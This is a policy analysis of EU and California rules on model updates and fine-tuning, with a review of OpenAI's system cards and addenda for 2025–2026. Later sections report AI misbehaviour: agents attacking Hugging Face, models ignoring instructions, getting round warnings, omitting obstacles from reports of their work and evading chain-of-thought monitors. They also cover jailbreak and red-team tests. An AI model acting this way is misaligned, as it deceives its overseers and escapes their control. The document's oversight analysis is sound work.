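The Commission set the threshold high because it wanted a criterion that companies could check easily and wanted most of them to be able to build on existing models without the paperwork required of a provider. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson who pointed out that many European businesses don't develop their own models. These are good reasons for exempting a firm that adapts a chatbot to its product catalogue, but they don't address the loss of safeguards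 through fine-tuning.

The European Commission says a large modification should bring systemic-risk duties because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how it will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effect of smaller modifications. If so, the provider of a model with systemic risk should assess the risk that small modifications could remove its safeguards.

That division of labour works reasonably well when the developer keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning as a service, because it can screen the training data and test the result. It works badly for open weights, because the developer can't stop somebody from removing the refusals after release, even if it foresees this. And if the original model has no systemic risk, these rules don't require either the developer or the modifier to assess the danger.

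A lower threshold would do little to prevent deliberate misuse, since someone who strips a model's safeguards to build a weapon won't file the documentation. It would help more with accidents. For example, a hospital supplier that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes may not realise that it now refuses fewer requests than the original. A lighter duty, such as repeating a standard set of refusal tests and passing the results to customers, would address that without making the supplier a full provider.

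According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, the Commission's spring 2025 draft set a much lower threshold, under which a modification using more than about 3×10^21 operations would have counted as creating a new model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) instead describes the draft as already using a third of the original model's compute. Wilson Sonsini's account is more convincing, because 3×10^21 is a third of 10^22, and the final guidelines confirm that the Commission changed its threshold for general-purpose models after the consultation. For an original model trained with 3×10^25 operations, the final threshold is over 3,000 times higher than the draft's figure, but even the draft's figure is 100,000 times the compute used in the ten-example fine-tune.

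Some researchers propose looking at the modified model itself. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study prepared for the Commission's research centre, bases the decision about whether a model is new on changes in its behaviour. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg) proposes a hybrid legal test. Measuring behaviour could reveal that a model no longer refuses requests it used to refuse, even if the change took little compute. But the modifier would have to run the tests before it knew whether it had any duties, and somebody would have to choose the tests and decide how large a difference was significant.

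The European Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes it necessary, but it doesn't appear to have changed the threshold in 2026. It repeated the one-third test and both fallbacks that spring in answers on its AI Act help site. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 2026, giving April 28 in one place and July 18 in another. The year looks like a mistake, since the official text is dated July 18, 2025, and the note describes no new rule for modifiers.

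Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those aren't enough. The Commission would therefore probably ask a company in Cursor's position about its compute before fining it.

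## EU duties when the original provider updates its own model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that further trains its own model never creates a new one, however much compute it uses. It has to keep the existing model's documents up to date instead. For example, Cursor probably became the provider of a new model when it built Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, using three times the training compute of Kimi K2.5. If Moonshot had done the same training, it would only have updated its existing model.

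### One pre-training run, one model

Under section 2.2 of the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities from a large amount of data. Anything the provider later develops from that run, or has someone else develop on its behalf, is the same model, even if it is a point release with its own name and release date.

It's less clear how the rule applies to distilled models. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make a model hard to delineate, which suggests that a small model can share its teacher's lifecycle. But training a small model from random weights on trillions of tokens looks like a large pre-training run of its own. Continued pre-training is also unclear, because it builds general abilities but starts from existing weights.

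The European Commission had first proposed a compute test for providers too. Its April 2025 draft, in *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), distinguished "distinct models" from "model versions". For the duties that apply to all providers, a company created a distinct model if it modified its own model using more than about 3×10^21 operations. For the systemic-risk duties, the modification had to change the systemic risk significantly, which the Commission would presume if it used more than about 3×10^24 operations.

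The draft would have produced odd results. In the earlier example, a model trained with 4×10^26 operations gets 10^24 operations of further training, which is over 300 times the lower threshold but only a third of the higher one. The update would have been a distinct model that needed its own technical documentation and training-data summary, but the Commission wouldn't have presumed it was distinct for risk assessment. Almost any serious post-training of a flagship model would have passed the lower threshold.

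In the final guidelines, the Commission gives one reason for the broad definition: developers build models iteratively and in interlinked ways, so it is difficult to say where one model ends. It doesn't explain why it dropped the compute test for providers, though it had warned in the draft that this part was "especially likely to change".

The Commission's reason is sound but incomplete. It is just as hard to tell where one model ends and a new one begins when another company does the fine-tuning, yet the Commission kept a compute test for that case. A better argument for treating the two cases differently is that the original provider already has duties for the model, so those duties continue whether or not an update counts as a new model, whereas a downstream modifier has no such duties until it becomes a provider.

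The change also made the timing vaguer. Under the draft, a provider had to update its technical documentation when it made a different version available, an event outsiders can often observe. The final text only requires the provider to keep the documentation current throughout the model's lifecycle.

Providers of older models may benefit most if an update counts as the same model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before August 2, 2025. The guidelines define placing on the market as the first time a company makes a model available. If a point release from late 2026 is the same model as its 2025 base, its provider can argue that the 2027 deadline applies. I don't think the Commission intended this, but it follows fairly directly from the two rules.

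If an update will take a model's total training compute past the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, the provider must still notify the Commission within two weeks of learning this. For example, a model trained with 8×10^24 operations would cross the threshold if its provider later added 3×10^24 of reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1×10^25. Under the guidelines, providers should therefore monitor their compute after release.

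### Technical documentation and the training-data summary

Article 53 of the AI Act requires two sets of technical documentation. The provider has to give the first to the AI Office only on request. It covers matters such as the model's architecture, training process, data, compute and energy consumption. The provider must offer the second, without being asked, to companies that build the model into their own products. It covers the model's intended tasks, technical specifications, integration requirements and training data.

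Providers must keep both sets of documentation current, the one for the AI Office and the one for companies that build on the model. An update can make either inaccurate. If a provider adds image input to a text model, the companies that build on it need to know. After a round of reinforcement learning that changes only the weights, the companies' set may need few edits, while the AI Office's set would need new figures for compute and training. In the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories also commit to keeping both sets current. Providers don't have to publish either set.

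Providers must publish a summary of the content used to train their models. The European Commission issued the form for it in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider must update the summary when it trains a model further on additional data that the summary needs to reflect. Updates are due every six months, or sooner if the new data requires a "materially significant" change. The revised summary must carry the date of the update and appear at the same time as the modified model.

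This is more precise than California's AB 2013, which has no schedule, but it is based on changes to the summary rather than to the model. A developer that fine-tuned a model to be far better at cyberattacks, using kinds of data the summary already describes, could probably wait for the six-month revision. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra also covers later releases of that model, which fits the lifecycle rule well.

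### When a Model Report needs an update

For models with systemic risk, the most demanding rules are in the Code's safety and security chapter. Measure 7.6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the model's systemic risks. The measure lists five examples of such grounds.

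| Ground for an update | Illustration |
|---|---|
| A condition that the report said would undo its justification has come true | The report relied on the model failing a certain hacking test, and the model now passes it. |
| The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or will | The Code mentions further post-training, additional tools and more computing at use. |
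| The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially, or will | Customers start running a chat model as an unsupervised agent. |
| A serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one | Another company's comparable model breaks out of its test environment. |
| New developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate | Researchers find a way of prompting that reveals abilities the tests missed. |

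Propensities are a model's behavioural tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive. Affordances are what its setting lets it do, including the tools and computing power it can use. Giving the model a new browser therefore counts if it makes a material difference, whereas under SB 53 it probably isn't a modification of the model. Three of the five grounds can apply even if the company has changed nothing. For example, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, other signatories with similar models arguably had to consider whether their own reports still held.

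The opening sentence of Measure 7.6 sets a narrower test than its second example. The update described earlier raised a model's score on a virology test from 30 to 42 percent without reaching any level the company considered dangerous. The justification for accepting the risk may still hold, in which case the opening sentence would not require a new report. The second example would, because the update materially changed the model's capabilities through post-training, and the Code lists that as a ground without any further condition. I think the second reading is better, though a company could reasonably defend the first. Google has signed the Code, but its own framework uses the narrower wording. OpenAI's governance framework does too, though it gives further post-training as an example.

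A signatory is supposed to use lighter, often automated evaluations to notice grounds for an update. It chooses when to run them, for instance after a certain amount of time or training compute, or when it gives more users access, and must justify these trigger points in its safety framework. If the conditions for an update are met, it must carry out a full risk assessment, though it needn't repeat parts of the last one that are still appropriate.

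The full assessment is a lot of work for a point release. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations and normally requires independent outside evaluators. The revised report must include a version number, the date of the change and a changelog explaining what the company updated and why. SB 53 does not require a changelog.

### Deadlines and the six-month rule

If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated Model Report, it must finish the risk assessment and the revised report before releasing the change. If something else triggers the update, such as an incident, the company has "a reasonable amount of time". The AI Office must receive the revised report within five business days of the company's final approval, so the report may arrive after the changed model is public.

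The company can delay sending the report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. If it does, it must send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for accepting the risks and describing any material changes to the wider risk landscape. It is unclear from Measure 7.7 whether the 15 days are in addition to the usual five.

A separate rule applies to each signatory's most capable models on the market. Their Model Reports need an update at least every six months, unless one of three exceptions applies:

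- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
- The company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk the company has identified.

The first exception omits the word "materially". Taken literally, this means the company must update its report after six months even if the change since the last one is small. This handles the forty small training rounds discussed earlier fairly well, because the company has to account for all of them together, even though each might have been too small to count as substantial under SB 53. The rule stops applying when the model is no longer among the company's most capable, even if millions of people still use it.

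The second exception doesn't strictly cover a company that plans a stronger point release next month, because the lifecycle rule treats that release as part of a model already on the market, not a new one. But the Code's glossary lets "model" refer to a particular version where the context requires it, so the company could probably use the exception anyway. It would still need to update the report before the point release if the changes were material.

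### Models judged similarly safe or safer

The lighter treatment depends on a comparison with a "safe reference model". This model must either have gone on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have been through the full risk assessment, with its Model Report already received by the AI Office. The company must know the reference model well, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

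The newer model then has to meet three conditions for each systemic risk. The company must not foresee any materially different way the risk could arise. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. And the company must not know of any other difference, such as weaker safeguards or a new tool, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

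The glossary treats each version as a separate model for these comparisons, so a company can compare a point release with its predecessor. If the release passes the comparison for every risk, the company can skip the six-month update, the outside evaluators and any public summary of the report. The company must still meet the main duty in Measure 7.6, but a release that really is no riskier would seldom undermine the earlier justification.

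A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, called the safer-models clause "pretty broad ranging". The clause lets the company choose the benchmarks and judge the results, but requires it to allow a safety margin for uncertainty. It helps flagship updates less than it might seem, because companies usually train a flagship further to raise its scores. Cheap models that perform below an assessed flagship should benefit most.

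Under the definition of a reference model, a version that skipped parts of the full assessment apparently can't serve as the reference for the next one. This limits a company's ability to pass a series of slightly stronger versions by comparing each with the one before. If a reference model later stops qualifying, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

### What the public sees and who has signed

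Signatories publish a summarised Model Report, or an update to one, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The measure doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, so in practice the company decides first. If no public summary appears after a point release, outsiders can't tell whether the company judged the update immaterial, sent a full report to the AI Office, or broke its commitment.

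Signatories also keep a more detailed file for the AI Office, covering the model's architecture, its place in larger systems, its evaluations and its safeguards. They must keep it up to date and retain it for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. A company that replaces a classifier should record the change there even if it doesn't need to revise the Model Report, but the Office sees the file only if it asks.

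The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Many of the 21 don't make models with systemic risk, so the safety chapter has no practical effect on them. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

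Meta, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Cursor aren't on the code of practice's list of signatories. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported Meta's refusal in July 2025. Under the Act, companies that haven't signed must still keep their technical documentation current and publish the training-data summary. If a model has systemic risk, they must also assess and reduce that risk throughout its lifecycle. Non-signatories have to show the Commission that they comply by "alternative adequate means" and explain why those means are adequate.

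Non-signatories don't have to follow Measure 7.6, including its changelog, six-month rule and requirement to finish the report before release. The Commission might accept something similar from Meta, which already promises in its framework to publish a report after a material gain in dangerous capabilities. It might also accept something quite different. The European Commission confirms in its answers about the Code that signatories can withdraw at any time.

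### A point release on an unchanged base

Suppose a signatory pre-trains a model with 3×10^25 operations, notifies the Commission and launches the model with a Model Report. Five months later, it applies another 1.2×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning and adds a browser and a tool for running code. The model's score on a test of hacking skills rises from 35 to 50 percent. The company plans to release the updated model under a new version number on Friday, October 2, 2026.

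The extra training uses 40 percent as much compute as the original training. A downstream modifier that did this would exceed the one-third threshold and become the provider of a new model. Here, the original provider has updated its own model. The table lists the provider's duties.

| Document | Does the release require it? | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of systemic risk | No, the company has already notified the Commission | – | – |
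| Technical documentation | Yes, a revision | Kept current, with no fixed day | The AI Office, on request |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes, a revision covering the tools and other changes | Kept current, with no fixed day | Those companies |
| Copyright policy | No new one, but the existing policy applies to the new data | – | – |
| Training-data summary | Only if the new data calls for a change | With the release if the change is materially significant, otherwise at the six-month revision | The public |
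| Model Report | Yes, an update with a changelog | Complete before the release | The AI Office |
| Summary of the Model Report | Only if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks | No fixed day | The public |

The Model Report needs an update because the training and the tools have both materially changed what the model can do. The release can't count as similarly safe because a 15-point gain in hacking is not minor. If the new evaluations take 20 business days and the company wants to approve the report on Thursday, October 1, it has to start them by September 3.

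The company would then have to get the report to the AI Office by October 8, six days after the release. If the Office agreed that the company was acting in good faith, the company could submit the interim report first and the full report on October 22, or on October 29 if the extra time starts after the usual five days. Users might have had the model for almost four weeks before the Office saw the complete test results.

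If the company had added the tools without any training, the list would be shorter, but the Model Report would probably still need an update because the Code expressly mentions "access to additional tools". The training-data summary wouldn't change. If the reinforcement learning had used only kinds of tasks that the summary already describes, the public might get no new EU document for this release. EU law doesn't require a system card, although the company may need to publish a report in California.

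### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The year of leniency for signatories that hadn't yet put all their commitments into practice ended the same day.

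*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. To do this for a point release, the Commission would have to know the release was coming. Signatories' Model Reports should help, since they outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. The earlier date seems more likely because August 29 was a Saturday. One set concerned security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published training-data summaries or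 taken part in informal talks with the Office.

Mondaq's account doesn't link either set to a particular model update. The questions about monitoring come closest, since monitoring is one way a provider learns that its Model Report is out of date. The second set shows that the Office's work is still basic. It can hardly check whether companies revise their summaries on time when so many haven't published a first one. So far, there is no public case of the Commission penalising a company for a late or missing update.

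On September 11, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) also reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission wouldn't comment on which model versions are available in the EU, so outsiders can't match versions to the reports they should have.

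Companies that build on a model are better placed to notice when an update changes its behavior but the provider's documentation stays the same, and they can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2) of the Act. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the general complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about these duties, so ordinary users can't use it to report that documentation wasn't updated. Employees and contractors can use a separate, anonymous whistleblower channel, which may be the AI Office's best chance of learning that a company failed to revise a Model Report when it should have. The drafters of the safety chapter had urged the Commission to expand the Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also recommended a separate foresight unit, because nobody at the Office had the job of following frontier AI developments.

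## What developers published for point releases in 2025 and 2026

Developers send the EU's Model Reports to the AI Office, so outsiders mostly learn about a changed model from its system card or addendum. OpenAI's record is the easiest to follow because the company updates its models often and posts dated cards on one website. It published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, an addendum for GPT-5.1 that November, and a full card for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect.

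### GPT-4.1 and the missing card

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, at first only through its API. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a company spokesperson saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so wouldn't get its own system card. OpenAI seems to have meant that GPT-4.1 wasn't among the most capable models of the day. The spokesperson can't have meant SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, because the law didn't exist yet.

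In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, OpenAI responded to a request for more detail by pointing to its Preparedness Framework and a 2023 blog post. The framework prioritizes new or updated deployments with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that earlier safeguards reports don't address. The blog post discusses concentrating on models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

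The same words limit the scope of the White House commitments of July 2023. OpenAI evidently takes "current" to mean the frontier on the day of the release. If the word meant the frontier of July 2023, GPT-4.1 would very likely have needed a report, since OpenAI promoted it as an improvement on GPT-4o, which was itself newer than GPT-4.

The passage from the Preparedness Framework is a better reason for skipping some tests than for publishing nothing, because it concerns severe harms, and much of a system card covers ordinary failures such as complying with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in the same week as GPT-4.1. Neither reached the "High" level in any of the framework's three risk categories, and o4-mini was a small, cheap model. OpenAI still published a full card for them, with scores for refusals, jailbreaks, false claims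 and bias, and findings from outside testers including METR and Apollo Research.

SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, ran its own tests on GPT-4.1. It set the model up as a financial adviser, using the same system prompt as in its GPT-4o tests, which contained 11 security directives. In more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. OpenAI had advised customers to write more explicit prompts for the new model, but adding its recommendations to the old prompt didn't help and sometimes raised the error rate. A prompt written from scratch did better but took four to five hours of work.

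The comparison probably favoured GPT-4o, because SplxAI reused the prompt from its tests of that model. Going off topic is also far less serious than a catastrophic risk. But businesses switching models would want to know that their old instructions might stop working, and OpenAI could have warned them in even a short addendum. Dominik Jurinčić, a SplxAI researcher, told CyberScoop that he expected many businesses to switch because OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as a sort of successor to GPT-4o.

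Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, complained only that the company should have been clearer about backing away from an earlier promise. He accepted that people can disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, and thought it better for OpenAI to drop a commitment than to keep one it didn't follow.

In May 2025 OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and GPT-4.1 mini for all users, including free ones. It said that GPT-4.1, though faster and better than GPT-4o, wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need the same safety reporting. OpenAI has a web page of continuing test results. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* describes the page as covering harmful content, jailbreaks and how well models follow instructions. Such a page can provide scores for a model that has no system card, but it doesn't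 replace an account of what changed and which risks the company considered before release.

The spokesperson's answer wouldn't be enough under SB 53. The law treats a model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a frontier model whatever its rank, and a company's second-best model can easily exceed that threshold. To say that a model is "not a frontier model", the company would have to make a claim about training compute, which outsiders couldn't easily check.

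### The GPT-5.1 addendum

GPT-5.1 came in two versions: Instant, which is more conversational, and Thinking, which adjusts how long it reasons to suit the question. OpenAI published the addendum on November 12, 2025. Most of its new tests concern everyday harms. OpenAI measured how often each version avoided producing forbidden content in deliberately difficult conversations, how well it resisted known jailbreaks, and how it handled harmful requests that combined text with images. One newer test covered conversations with users who show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and another covered unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

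OpenAI reported that Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment and hateful language, sexual content, and self-harm requests that included images. Instant resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor, while Thinking did about as well as before.

OpenAI compared Instant with two earlier versions. The new model beat the GPT-5 Instant of August 2025 on every measure in the main set of tests, but did slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance.

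Google and Meta always compare an update with the last version that had a full report. This catches small changes that add up over time, but it can hide a decline since the previous version. OpenAI avoided the problem by also comparing the update with the version just before it, which takes little extra work once a company has the scores.

Some of the evidence came from A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared its behaviour with the old version's. Undesired responses in sensitive conversations are so rare that most of these results were statistically weak. OpenAI did have high confidence that Thinking had improved on emotional reliance, although the model had regressed slightly on the offline test of the same problem. OpenAI attributes such differences to the test conditions. The offline conversations are long and close to a worst case, while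 the A/B tests reflect ordinary use.

Some members of the public used GPT-5.1 in the A/B tests before the addendum came out. SB 53 wasn't in force yet, but such a trial might count as deployment under that law.

OpenAI referred readers to the GPT-5 card for the most severe risks. It continued to treat the new models as High risk in biology and chemistry and kept the corresponding safeguards. It tested near-final versions for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research) and concluded that they had no plausible chance of reaching High, but it didn't publish the scores.

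Relying on the older card is fairly reasonable for biology, because a model that already has the High safeguards needs new tests mainly to show whether it has reached the next level, Critical. It's less satisfactory for cybersecurity, where GPT-5.1 was below High and readers would want to know how far below. They can't learn that from the GPT-5 card. The addendum also doesn't mention outside evaluators, whose involvement a large developer must now describe in an SB 53 report.

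Anthropic gave a more specific reason for a shorter assessment when it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. In an addendum to the Claude 4 system card, it explained that the model met neither the fourfold effective compute condition nor the six-month condition, relative to Claude Opus 4, for a comprehensive assessment under its old policy. It ran a narrower set of tests voluntarily. The six-month claim was easy to believe because Opus 4 was less than three months old, but the effective compute claim rested on Anthropic's own measurements.

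### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI didn't document its coding models consistently even before SB 53. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had its own card, but in the list that ConductAtlas captured, GPT-5.2-Codex has only an addendum to the GPT-5.2 card. That card was itself an update to the GPT-5 card, so a reader needed all three documents for complete information. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, had its own card again.

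*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Within days a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The group claimed that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework, not that a transparency report was missing.

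According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity risk. The safeguards are meant to stop the model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI had given GPT-5.3-Codex that rating but didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing it.

OpenAI answered that the special safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the model's system card to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

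Even on OpenAI's reading, the company still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't be sure, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for autonomous tasks. Leading a benchmark doesn't prove that a model can work alone for long periods, but OpenAI was using the lack of autonomy to justify omitting a safeguard, so the uncertainty arguably counts more against the company than against its critics.

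The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before the release. That seems like good practice, and it may also matter legally. If OpenAI's card narrowed the framework's requirement, rather than only explaining what it already meant, OpenAI would have had to publish and justify that as a change to the framework, which is an odd thing to do in a system card for one model.

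SB 53 has a good-faith defence for false statements, but that defence doesn't obviously extend to the separate duty to follow the framework, so a good-faith misreading might not excuse a breach. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires companies only to adopt a plan of their choice, follow it and be honest about it.

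The complaint seems to have had no public outcome. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the state's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on other laws. The Midas Project would probably have to base the same complaint about a new model on a different document, because OpenAI has since designated its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, as its framework for SB 53.

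The Midas Project's case relied on OpenAI's own system card, which disclosed the High rating, and OpenAI's framework, which set out what should follow from that rating. The Midas Project didn't need to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was a "new" or "substantially modified" model, as it would have if it had complained about a missing report. That complaint would also have required showing that the model was over the compute threshold.

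### OpenAI's releases from January to November 2026

The table lists named models that OpenAI released after SB 53 took effect. GPT-6 Astra and the first GPT-6 Sol and Luna belong to a new generation, but are included because the later versions build on them. The table omits updates that didn't change a model's name, including three between August and October.

| Model | Released in 2026 | What OpenAI published |
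|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5 | Full card |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro | March 5 | Full card for Thinking, not covering Pro |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | Full card, revised the next day |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, limited preview | June 26 | A card for the preview |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, public release | July 9 | Full card |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Full card, revised on September 9 |
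| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | By September 23 | A card for Luna, which a later addendum updates |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Late September | A safety section in the announcement; no separate card found |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October | Addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card, dated October 26 |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | October | Addendum, dated October 30 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November | Full card, dated November 17 |

OpenAI published a card or an addendum for most of these releases. Full cards are more common than addenda, and several cover point releases. The distinction between frontier models and the rest, which OpenAI used to explain the missing GPT-4.1 card, does little to predict which of these releases got a full card. Even Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family, shares one with the flagship.

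GPT-6.1 Sol is the least certain case. OpenAI released it a day after abandoning a more advanced model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had ignored instructions and behaved unpredictably in testing, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes the model as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol and includes a section on deploying it safely. OpenAI's list of recent safety documents doesn't include a card for GPT-6.1 Sol, but it also omits the existing GPT-6.2 card, so the omission is weak evidence that no card was published.

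The upgrade was large enough that it mattered whether it needed new documentation. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol scored more than twice as high as GPT-6 Sol on a test of scientific work. Its failure rate in a stress test of safety during computer use fell from 17.4 to 4.3 percent, and the rate at which it tried to get around warnings fell from 64.4 to 23.5 percent. The more expensive GPT-6 Astra still did better on both, at 2.4 and 17.4 percent.

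If GPT-6.1 Sol is a frontier model, a change this big would probably make it "substantially modified" under any interpretation based on what the model can do. OpenAI would then have to publish a transparency report. A launch post could serve as the report, without a separate system card, if it had all the required items. These include a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, and scores for respecting users' limits wouldn't be enough to meet that requirement.

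SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish a report on GPT-6.1 Astra, the version that had done worse in testing, because the reporting duty begins with deployment and OpenAI never deployed it. OpenAI's decision to drop the model still drew wide coverage.

#### What an addendum can contain

The addenda from October 2026 are much broader than the one for GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has more than 20 headings, including hidden malicious instructions, health advice, users under 18, false claims, and whether the model respects warnings and automated reviewers. One test checks whether the model, while working on difficult hacking problems, declines to exploit a honeypot, which is a planted temptation to misbehave.

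GPT-Rosalind-6 is a specialised model for the life sciences. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has a section on each of the three severe-risk categories. The biology and chemistry section includes eight tests, among them troubleshooting virology experiments and predicting whether a coronavirus can enter cells. The addendum also covers safeguards and the rules for who may use the model. The GPT-5.1 addendum covered all three risk categories in one paragraph.

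Testing a biology model mainly on biology is reasonable. But a reader can't tell from the word "addendum" whether OpenAI repeated its tests for severe risks or relied on earlier tests. A law that required a "full card" for some updates and an "addendum" for others would accomplish little unless it also specified what each must contain, as SB 53 does for its reports.

The version number isn't a reliable guide either. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed commentary on the card, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, even though its version number is only a small step up from GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI also rated both it and the new Sol as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

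OpenAI found that both models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Both were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Crossing the self-improvement threshold would probably have justified a full report under Meta's written criteria. Weaker refusals alone wouldn't have met Google's test, which covers only gains in capability.

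OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a section on the company's internal use of the two models. SB 53 lets companies report on this subject to the state without publishing anything about it.

Full cards for frequent releases give readers a lot to sift through. Mowshowitz writes that much of a card has to be there in case something goes wrong but looks exactly as one would expect, and that he tries to skip those parts. An account of what changed since the last version, which SB 53 doesn't require, would help such readers more than another complete set of familiar results.

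#### Cards for previews and revisions after release

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-vetted partners on June 26 and to the public on July 9, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol Model Within ChatGPT 5.6*. OpenAI published one card for the preview and another for the public release, with the same risk ratings for all three models.

The first card is consistent with the view that giving a model to selected customers is already a deployment under SB 53, but OpenAI may instead have published it because the release had drawn so much attention. The preview was part of a voluntary safety review with the White House. SB 53 probably didn't require the second card, because opening access to an unmodified model doesn't seem to trigger a new report.

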